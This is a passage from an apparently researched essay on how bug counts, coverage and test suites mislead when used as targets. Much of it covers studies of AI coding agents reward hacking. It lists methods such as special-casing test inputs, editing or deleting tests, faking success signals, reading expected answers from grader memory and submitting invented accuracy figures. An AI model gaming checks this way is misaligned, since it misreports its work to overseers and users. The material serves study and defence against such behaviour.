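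Paying testers by the bug encourages them to run quick, shallow tests rather than search slowly for serious faults. It also gives them less reason to help one another or to investigate a bug thoroughly enough to write a useful report. Managers can skew the counts by assigning the buggiest code to testers they favour and the most stable code to testers they want to fire. Programmers know that testers are under pressure to report more bugs, so they may dismiss genuine reports as padding.

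Some companies also plot the number of bugs found each week to judge whether a product is ready for release. They expect the curve to peak early and then fall, so their staff work to produce that shape. Early on, testers report every variation of the same fault. Later, they rerun tests the program has already passed many times, and managers may even send them to the movies. At one company, staff wrote new bugs on Post-it notes and kept them on a cubicle wall until the official count was low enough to add more, but lost some when the notes fell off at night and the janitor swept them up.

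Kaner and Bond suggest that a manager should instead read a sample of each tester's reports and try to reproduce the bugs. The manager would check whether someone else could follow the steps and whether the tester narrowed down the cause. Kaner and Bond admit they had not seen anyone use this kind of evaluation in full, and it takes far more time than counting bugs.

### curl's bug bounty

A bug bounty extends payment by the bug to outsiders by offering money to anyone who reports a security vulnerability. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, ran one until AI-written reports overwhelmed it. Plausible reports had become easy to write, but checking one still took an expert's time. If one report in 50 earns $500, each is worth $10 on average to the sender. If each takes an hour to check, the maintainers spend 50 hours for every payment they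 make.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, first tried to discourage careless reports without ending the bounty. According to LWN, a news site that covers open-source software, he added a form asking people whether they had used AI. The form worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had. People he banned could open a new account the next day, and publicly shaming them helped only a little. He closed the bounty on 1 February 2026.

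Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April, curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate and almost all of them involved AI, but the worthless ones had largely disappeared. The maintainers were confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Ending the payments may have driven away people who were only after money, but that can't fully explain the improvement. AI tools were also getting better, and curl had changed where it accepted reports, leaving the HackerOne platform and then returning to it in March.

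Good reports can overwhelm a project too. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg described the main maintainers as strained and overloaded, and announced that people should report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where others could help assess them.

A later episode shows how much a bug count depends on definitions, even when nobody is paying for bugs. In November 2026, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects sent curl a list of 45 security vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and 3 as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

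The service therefore found 45 problems by its own count, 41 if ordinary bugs are included and 5 if only confirmed vulnerabilities are. The last figure also depends on the maintainers, who had recently raised their standard for calling a minor flaw a vulnerability. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but thought they labelled flaws as vulnerabilities much too readily. He added that AI tools tend to find bugs that no user has ever run into, which makes many of them less important. Rewarding an agent for each vulnerability it reported would encourage the same overstatement. Rewarding only confirmed vulnerabilities would be safer, but every reward would require a maintainer's time.

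### Counts as warning signs

Counts are more useful for deciding which code to examine. *A Methodology for Validating Software Product Metrics* (El Emam, 2000) describes organisations that set a threshold on a complexity metric and examine the code that exceeds it. When Bell Canada assessed software it was thinking of buying, its thresholds flagged 2% to 3% of the procedures and classes, which would be 200 to 300 in a system with 10,000 of them.

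A count used this way only has to pick out troublesome code more often than a random sample would, because the person who reads the code judges its quality. The dispute over size also matters less. If long classes contain more faults, it makes sense to read them first, and a plain line count may be enough to select them.

The interviewee whose organisation expected 15 million lines a month took the same view. They compared code volume to a canary in a coal mine, saying that a rise deserves attention but managers should not judge performance by it. In the survey by Lyu and colleagues, about 66% of respondents rated it effective to use code volume as a diagnostic signal rather than a productivity goal.

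Developers of coding agents can likewise track how many lines, functions and duplicated passages each patch contains without rewarding those numbers. If the average patch doubles in length after an update while the pass rate stays the same, someone should read the trajectories. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor discovered one flaw in their live training this way, when they saw that the model was making fewer and fewer edits.

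A warning sign stays useful only if the author isn't penalized for triggering it. If a long function automatically blocks a change, programmers will write functions just under the limit. Kaner and Bond note that several advocates of measurement would keep counts about individuals private, for the individual's own benefit. Adding up the counts for a whole team doesn't remove the pressure, because the total becomes a measure of the team's manager. Agents can come under the same pressure if reviewers give long patches lower grades simply because they were flagged. If those grades enter the reward, the agent is indirectly trained on the line count.

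## How much a passing test suite proves

A count of lines or commits doesn't show whether a program works. Tests are much better evidence, but they check only some of the inputs the program may receive. In the login example, a patch that refuses an empty password but lets in anyone who types a single space would pass the test for empty passwords.

Tests can also reject correct work. Suppose the test expects the exact message "Password required", although the issue never mentioned a message. A patch that refuses the login in different words would fail. This is called a false negative, while a false positive is wrong work that a grader accepts. Both occur even when nobody is trying to fool the tests.

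### Coverage and mutation testing

Code coverage is the share of a program that its tests run. Statement coverage counts statements, and decision coverage counts the branches taken at yes-or-no choices. Low coverage is a bad sign because a test can't find a fault in code it never runs. High coverage proves less, because tests that run every line without checking any results would catch little beyond crashes.

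Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects mistakes. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change such as a different operator or a deleted statement, and runs the tests on each one. If any test fails, the suite has "killed" that mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Suppose a website accepts passwords of at least 8 characters, and the tests try one with 3 characters and one with 12. These tests take both branches of the length check, so decision coverage is complete. But a mutant that requires more than 8 characters still gives the right result for both passwords, so it survives. Only a password of exactly 8 characters would kill it, and that test would also catch the same mistake made by a programmer. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them, and no tool can reliably identify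 them all.

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) tested whether coverage predicts how well a test suite finds faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random suites of fixed sizes from the developers' own tests for five Java programs. They judged each suite by how many mutants, copies of the program with small deliberate faults, it detected. Suites with higher coverage generally detected more mutants, but they also contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was usually low to moderate. For Joda Time, a date-handling library, it fell from at least 0.80 across suites of all sizes to roughly zero among suites of the same size. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted effectiveness no better than simple ones. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find under-tested code but advise against making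 it a target.

Their method assumes that killing mutants is a fair substitute for catching real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) checked this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, using 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared the program's test suite with and without a test that exposed it. Adding the test killed more mutants for 73% of the faults. Another 10% would have needed stronger or new kinds of mutant. The remaining 17% had no counterpart among mutants, mostly because the fix required a different algorithm or the removal of code. An agent that misunderstands an issue could easily make mistakes of this kind, and a good mutation score would give little assurance that the tests would catch them.

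Just and colleagues also found that mutation scores tracked the detection of real faults more closely than statement coverage did. In 2018, Papadakis and colleagues seemed to contradict them, reporting that the link between mutation scores and real fault detection was weak or negligible among suites of the same size. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including both Holmes and Just, argued in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020) that it was a mistake to hold size constant.

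Developers write tests to exercise a feature or expose a bug, and the suite grows as a result, not because they are aiming for a particular size. Evanco's objection to holding class size constant therefore largely applies to suite size too.

Chen and colleagues also pointed out that a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a suite catches a particular fault, has a maximum below 1. The maximum is even lower when nearly all suites have the same outcome. In one case, 23 of the 6,068 available tests could detect the fault. A random tenth of the tests would include at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time, which limits the correlation to about 0.56. The observed correlation was 0.31, which looks weaker than it is if the reader assumes a maximum of 1. This problem doesn't apply directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes's results, because they measured the share of mutants killed.

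In their own comparison, Chen and colleagues selected tests for 231 real faults and found that selecting by coverage or by mutants worked better than picking the same number of tests at random. The best method was to add tests until coverage stopped rising and then add tests that killed more mutants. Coverage is therefore a useful guide for someone trying to write good tests, but an agent rewarded for coverage could raise it with tests that check nothing.

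Coverage is also less informative when a language model writes tests for faulty code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, analysed about 101,000 tests that 11 models wrote for 318 Java methods. Coverage and mutation scores helped to compare models that worked from correct code, but coverage was unreliable when the code already contained the bug. A coding agent that tests its own patch may have the same problem. If it works out the expected results from its own faulty code, its tests can run every line and pass despite the fault.

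### Programs that searched for a passing patch

Researchers built systems that optimised against tests well before language models could write patches. GenProg, a prominent automatic repair system, started with a faulty program and a test suite with at least one failing test. It generated edited versions of the program, favoured those that passed more tests, and counted a version as fixed when it passed them all. The results appeared in a 2012 paper, *A systematic study of automated program repair: Fixing 55 out of 105 bugs for $8 each*. Researchers reported similar success with two related systems, RSRepair and AE.

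*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches and introduced Kali, a system that can only delete code or prevent it from running normally.

| System | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a patch that gives correct output on the test inputs | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
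| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

The number of bugs fell from 55 to 18 because the graders were faulty. Some checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not that its output was correct. For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of GenProg's patches produced correct output even on the inputs in the test suite.

Most of the patches that did pass were also wrong. Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. Deleting a feature that crashes stops the crash, and the suite passes if no test depends on what the feature does. Some patches removed features that users wanted or introduced security vulnerabilities. Qi and colleagues backed each verdict of "incorrect" with a test that exposed the defect.

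The researchers then corrected the graders, added the tests that the bad patches had failed, and ran GenProg again. It produced no patches at all, so the stronger tests eliminated the false successes but did not enable GenProg to find real fixes. The correct fixes may have been outside the range of edits it could make, or its search may have had too little guidance. For most bugs only one test failed at the start, so the number of tests passed couldn't show whether an edit was getting closer to a fix.

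Researchers call this failure patch overfitting, because the patch fits the tests without fixing the fault. The same test suites may have worked well enough for human programmers, because test results were better evidence of good work when the author already understood and shared the purpose of the task. A programmer asked to fix a crash knows that the feature should keep working and would rarely consider deleting it.

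An earlier study with human developers also failed to reveal the problem. It found that they could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones and with less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that this is less surprising if most of the patches just removed functionality.

### What false positives do in training

GenProg found very few correct patches, so most of its patches that passed the tests were wrong. The share of passing patches that are wrong depends on the agent's ability as well as on the tests. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and 40 are right, and the tests pass 95% of the right attempts and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 50 attempts pass, and 12 of those are wrong.

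| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| All attempts | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Of the 50 rewarded attempts, 12 (24%) are wrong. If only 10 of the 100 attempts had been right, the same tests would on average have rewarded 9.5 right attempts and 18 wrong ones, so about 65% of the rewards would have gone to wrong attempts. Rewards are therefore least reliable on hard tasks, where the agent has the most to learn.

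An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for these errors. Here, 50% of the attempts pass, so the true success rate is (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 40%. This correction can't be applied to individual rewards during training. If all 100 attempts are at the same issue, training reinforces the 12 wrong patches that passed as much as the 38 right ones, and discourages the 2 right patches that failed.

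The long-run effect of false positives depends on whether they are random. If they are, training still moves the agent towards right work, even though the tests are noisy. Suppose, as a simplification, that each new round of attempts has the same mix of right and wrong work as the attempts that passed in the previous round. If every wrong attempt has a 20% chance of passing, wrong work falls from 24% of the passing attempts in the first round to about 6% in the second.

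Suppose that the 12 wrong attempts all used the same shortcut, such as handling only the input that appears in the test, and that this shortcut always passes. Right attempts pass only 95% of the time, so the shortcut's share of passing attempts grows every round. It starts with 12 attempts against 40, and by the 24th round it produces more of the passing attempts than right work does. In practice, few shortcuts would work on every issue, so the change would be slower or incomplete, but even a small rate of false negatives gives a reliable shortcut an advantage.

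### Audits of benchmarks and training data

Recent audits have found both kinds of error in current test suites. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop using SWE-bench Verified after auditing it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 hard tasks in the audit had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI encouraged others to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks. Leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

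OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit of the replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. After coding agents investigated them, a researcher made the final decision and classified 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and the count was 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

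It found four main types of fault:

- Overly strict tests require details of the implementation that the prompt doesn't specify.
- Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that the agent can't reasonably infer.
- Misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
- Low-coverage tests don't fully check the requested feature, so incomplete fixes can pass.

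Of these faults, only low coverage mainly causes false positives. The others make tests reject reasonable work, which helps explain why tests from real projects are awkward to use for grading. The original developers wrote those tests to check one change, often after long discussions that the agent never sees.

A model can sometimes pass a broken task. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound ones would have scored at most about 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Low-coverage tests may explain some of these passes. In other cases the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or already known the original fix.

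Test scores can be even more misleading when an agent builds a whole program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. For a database, for example, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test did both in one query.

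Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One database passed 100% of the visible tests but 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written a separate routine for each feature and the routines didn't share information. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates tended to be larger for longer programs. Its 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in length.

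The most extreme example was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up the answers in that table, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the agent's attempts chose the table because it had the higher visible score. No training took place, so selecting on that score was enough to replace a partly working compiler with a useless one.

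Zhao and colleagues' name for the difference between the two scores, the "reward hacking gap", is too broad. They found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that did not work together or from unhandled edge cases. Combining features is also harder than building them separately, so a limited agent would show a gap even if it never exploited the tests. The difference is better understood as how far the visible score overstates the result.

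Wrong patches have also passed the tests used to select training data. Rajan examined data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Its developers had kept each trajectory because the final patch passed the task's tests. Rajan ran 873 patches whose text differed from the known correct fix and compared their results with the fix's. On a case described in the issue, 19.4% of the patches gave a different answer from the fix. A language model reviewed these differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches wrong. One removed the encryption and signature checks from a service that issues login tokens.

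The same method found that 5.4% of fixes were wrong in a second training set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% in a sample from a third, Open-SWE-Traces. These rates are approximate, because models made all the judgements and two reviewers of the first set disagreed about many cases. In two Open-SWE-Traces tasks, the tests checked only unrelated work that the original developers had included in the same change, so a patch that ignored the issue could earn the full reward.

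Audits can reach very different totals depending on what they count as wrong. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan confirmed errors in only 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%), while an auditing system, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts. The two audits used different models and attempts, but Rajan found that 542 of the 1,344 patches (about 40%) differed from the reference fix on a stated requirement. Rajan's stricter reviews did not confirm most of those differences as errors. Much of the disagreement between the audits may therefore be about which differences count as errors.

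A more capable agent also finds more weaknesses in the same tests. Rajan asked models to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue, and showed them part of the correct fix so that they could avoid it. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the correct fix on 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%, or 32.0% when it could not see the fix. Some of these patches may be valid alternatives, so the figures are not exact error rates. But a false positive rate measured with one model may be too low for a newer model, or for the same model after more training.

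Direct evidence that leaky tests harm training is still limited. Rajan cites an experiment on short Python problems, with an analysis plan fixed in advance, in which false positives changed results on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. Short problems leave less room for partial fixes than whole repositories do. Rajan also cites Arctic-SWE, a project that strengthened the tests in three repository-based training sets and reported better training results.

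### Remedies and their costs

Hidden tests prevent an agent from copying the expected answers, as the fake compiler did. But if the hidden tests determine the reward, training still favours whatever passes them. Hidden tests can also increase false negatives, because the agent can't discover a requirement that appears only in the tests. Developers can reduce this problem by putting every requirement in the prompt, but that takes work and may make the task less realistic.

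Showing the agent more demanding tests had mixed results in SpecBench. As with GenProg, better tests can't make up for missing ability. When the visible tests included combinations of features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database, but it grew by 25 points for the compiler and barely changed for several other programs.

Language models make it easy to add tests, but many of the tests they write are wrong. Rajan had a model write tests to block known bad patches, and 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix. One test asserted the opposite of the function's documented behavior. Another model then judged whether the tests blocked the bad patches. Rajan could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running the tests, and 30 of those were wrong.

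A more reliable method is to run each new test on both patches and check that it passes on the correct fix and fails on the wrong one. With these checks, Rajan found a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM training data. But a test that accepts one correct fix may still reject others. In 15 of the cases Rajan reviewed, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did.

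Stricter tests therefore reward less wrong work but can also reject more right work. If stricter tests passed only 5% of the wrong work and 70% of the right work in the earlier example of 100 attempts, they would reward 28 right attempts and 3 wrong ones. The share of rewarded attempts that are wrong would fall from 24% to about 10%, but the tests would reject 12 right attempts instead of 2. If those rejections are random, the agent may just learn more slowly. If the tests reject every solution that is built differently from the reference, training teaches the agent to imitate the original programmer's incidental choices.

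Developers can also apply the idea behind mutation testing to graders. Rajan tried this on 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, where agents submit scientific results. He altered correct outputs in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows, and ran the altered outputs through the tasks' graders. Five graders accepted outputs they should have rejected. One accepted a table with invalid values in place of the answers because it checked only the number of rows and each table's minimum value. Attacks by a language model had not exposed any of the five. For software tests, the main drawback of mutation testing is the computing time. If a task has 1,000 mutants and its tests take two minutes, checking the mutants one after another takes about 33 hours.

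Removing bad tasks is simpler, but a task that no agent passes may be broken or just difficult, and it takes an expert's time to tell which. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours preparing its second version and repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, an average of about 50 minutes each. When Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark, it still found patches for 23 of them that passed the tests without doing the work.

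## Agents that manipulate the tests

A weak test suite can pass incorrect work from an agent that was trying to do the job. An agent can also game the grader instead of doing the job. In the SpecBench experiments of Zhao and colleagues, for example, one agent replaced its compiler with a table of expected outputs. Researchers have since measured how often agents game graders, what makes this more common, and how learning to do it in training affects a model.

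### Ways to pass without doing the work

In the login example, the agent's job is to make the website refuse an empty password. It has several ways to pass the tests without doing so:

- **Special-casing.** The agent writes code that recognises the exact input in the test and returns the expected answer. A more elaborate version counts how often the test has called it, so that it can answer the same question differently the second time.
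- **Editing or deleting tests.** The agent rewrites the test to accept an empty password, or removes it.
- **False success signals.** The agent's code ends the test run early with a signal that means "passed", or returns an object that counts as equal to anything the test compares it with.
- **Altered timing.** If the score depends on speed, the agent interferes with the clock and leaves the program as slow as it was.

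An agent can manipulate a test in several ways in a single run. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a task in which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. The model's code searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned it. The code also switched off the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the routine seemed to take almost no time.

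Some behaviour is harder to classify. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes a program that solved the problem correctly for small inputs but printed 0 for all large ones, because 0 was usually right. The paper counts this as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, since it might be the agent's best effort at a problem it couldn't solve. It classifies another case the same way, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the test files after passing the tests, probably because it had learned to tidy up. Decisions like these change the reported rates substantially.

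### How often agents do it

Rates of test manipulation range from 0% to 100% of runs, partly because only some experiments give the agent an honest way to pass.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, o3 did it in about 30% of runs, including every run on one task. METR suggests the difference may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though the tasks may also have been harder.

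In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests for problems from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, to contradict the task descriptions. One version has a single wrong expected value, and the other has two tests that require different results from the same operation. Agents had instructions to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so they could pass only by breaking those instructions.

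OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one wrong value and 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong value. The 54% is stronger evidence of deliberate manipulation. A programmer who trusts a single odd test may be making an honest mistake, because real test suites are sometimes right when the description is wrong. But passing contradictory tests takes code that gives two answers to the same question, which nobody writes by mistake.

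Gabor and colleagues gave three commercial agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. On the 145 problems with sound tests, which an honest solution could pass, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers in 0.7% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Code in 2.1% and Gemini CLI in none, although Gemini CLI altered the test file once. The other nine problems had tests that rejected valid answers. For one of them, any pair of numbers that met certain conditions was a valid answer, but the test accepted only 20250126 and 1. Codex hard-coded answers to four of these nine problems, Claude Code to three and Gemini CLI to two.

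Nine problems are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the difference is large and agrees with ImpossibleBench's results. This means that if a training set contains many tests that no honest solution can pass, those tests reject good work and reward only attempts that cheat or happen to guess the hidden requirement.

Agents also cheat when honest work would succeed. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on realistic multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data and then training a small model on it. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and found that the script never opened the model file. The agent then invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty model file. Thaman also made harder variants of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same loopholes.

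| Model | Runs with an exploit, standard tasks | Harder variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models exploited the harder variants more often, although the increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are too small to be reliable individually. When Thaman chained tasks, exploits became much more common at the fifth step. That was the first step where the agent couldn't check its own output, because the grader used data the agent never saw. Hidden data prevents copying, but it may also make an agent less confident that honest work will pass.

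Most of these figures describe models from 2025. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects METR's findings from 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack about 80% of its runs on an early version of a set of tasks called MirrorCode. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in June, cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on the same software tasks with the same set-up.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, showed some newer models ten passing programs from an agent that had learned to hack, then gave each model a new task. Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 84.9% of its submissions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 76.7%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Nobody supplies hacked examples in ordinary use, so these rates don't describe it. But agents often build on code that other agents wrote, and one hacking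 agent may influence the rest.

### The comparison with people

METR pays people to attempt the same tasks as models so that it can compare the two, and it pays more for better scores. It knew of only one case in which a person cheated the way models do. But people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and a few used them. METR therefore thinks people might behave more like models if those simpler ways were unavailable.

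This comparison is limited because it covers contractors on set tasks, who may behave differently from employees with a deadline and a failing test. People do corrupt a test when their own rating depends on it, as the South Carolina teacher did when she gave her students the answers. Still, few of METR's contractors attacked the scoring code even with a monetary incentive, which fits Austin's view that people bring some motivation of their own to the job.

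The difference doesn't seem to come from models misunderstanding the task. After o3 planned one of its hacks, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its actions were fine. In Thaman's experiments, models with visible reasoning gave an explicit rationale for 72% of their exploits, usually that the shortcut was efficient or that time was short.

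### How training produces the habit

A hack that fools the grader earns the same reward as an honest pass, so training can teach a model to hack routinely. Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) observed this in OpenAI's training runs, where models hacked coding tasks and often wrote in their reasoning that they were doing so. Rogero quotes one model's reasoning, "We can circumvent verify to always return true", where "verify" is the function that checks the answer. Baker and colleagues fixed the loopholes in the tasks as models found them.

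Comparisons between related models also suggest that reinforcement learning makes exploits more common. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a design and early training, but R1-Zero received far more reinforcement learning. Thaman measured exploits in 0.6% of V3's runs and 13.9% of R1-Zero's. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

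*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Exploit rates rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. The average rise was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on other tasks. This difference would be expected if the models had learned to use exploits from coding tasks in training. Part of the increase may reflect ability, since some of the earlier models were too weak to carry out more complicated exploits.

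Hu and colleagues deliberately induced reward hacking in four open models by training them with a grader that had three known loopholes. They checked the results with a stricter grader. When the instructions described the loopholes, the pass rate rose on the training grader but stayed near zero on the strict one, so the models were being rewarded almost entirely for hacks. Instructions that prohibited hacking delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. When asked, one model could still identify the tricks as reward hacks, but it described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

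Teaching a model good principles beforehand didn't prevent hacking either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b on a set of written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, and then on coding tasks with loopholes. Without the rules, training on those tasks raised the original model's hacking rate on impossible LiveCodeBench problems from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the rules also learned to hack, even when Khursheed and colleagues kept rewarding them for following the rules. The rules did have some lasting effect, since those models still hacked less than the original on written tasks that were unlike the coding ones.

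Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce hacking, however. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, describes an attempt to produce it in Qwen 3 models with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution that were wrong but passed weak tests.

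EleutherAI then trained models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and gpt-oss-20b both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that request, gpt-oss-20b still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 did so in fewer than 5%.

These results are compatible with the others because training can only reinforce an exploit that turns up in some attempt. Hu and colleagues had supplied their exploits in advance, through the instructions or through documents the models had been trained on, while EleutherAI gave only disguised hints. A developer who sees no exploits in one model's training run therefore can't infer that the tasks are safe for a different model or a much longer run.

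### Whether more capable models hack more

Evidence is mixed on whether hacking rises with ability. In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Gabor and colleagues found no clear trend over time across developers, but a downward trend among Anthropic's reasoning models. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, though none had a gap of zero.

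Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies count. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, a weaker model has 50 it can't solve honestly and cheats on 10% of those, while a stronger model has only 10 and cheats on 40% of those. The weaker model cheats on 5 tasks and the stronger one on 4, so the stronger model looks slightly better. If neither model can solve any of the 100 tasks honestly, then at the same rates the weaker model cheats on 10 and the stronger one on 40.

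A benchmark that stays the same while models improve can therefore show less cheating even if models have become more willing to cheat when stuck. Gabor and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results, and Thaman's harder variants support it. ImpossibleBench's finding that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks doesn't contradict this. All of those versions are equally impossible, so the original difficulty affects only how much code the agent must understand before it can cheat.

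Differences in training affect how often models hack at least as much as differences in ability do. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, after seeing ten hacked examples, GPT-5.5 hacked in almost none of its submissions, while Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models hacked in more than three quarters of theirs. Of the 13 models Thaman tested, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate and used no exploits on the standard tasks, while o3 had nearly the same success rate but used exploits in 11.8% of runs.

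### Instructions and a way out

Telling a model not to cheat has had very uneven effects. METR added one of four instructions to the RE-Bench task that asks for a faster training script and ran o3 20 times with each. Rogero reports the share of runs in which o3 proposed a hack in its first response.

| Added instruction, in shortened form | Runs with a planned hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
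| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| This will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, the difference between 80% and 70% is two runs, which could easily be chance. A small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, found hacking in 10 out of 10 runs, and a direct instruction not to copy the reference model made no difference. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification cut the hacking to 3 out of 10 runs, but rewriting the prompt as a casual request from a colleague brought it back.

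Instructions worked much better in some of the ImpossibleBench experiments. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. All the prompts forbade changing the tests, and the strictest also told the model to stop and explain the problem if it found a flawed test.

The option to stop gives the model something acceptable to do when it can't pass the tests, and METR's instructions did not offer it. Zhong and colleagues tested this more directly on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks by letting agents end the task and ask for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The METR task was also a different kind of problem, so the option to stop may not explain the whole difference in results.

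Under the standard training recipe, an agent that correctly reports a broken test scores 0, the same as one that writes nonsense, while an agent that cheats scores 1. A developer could reward accurate reports, but would have to know which tasks are broken. Otherwise the agent could collect the reward by calling every hard task impossible.

### Closing loopholes and catching hacks

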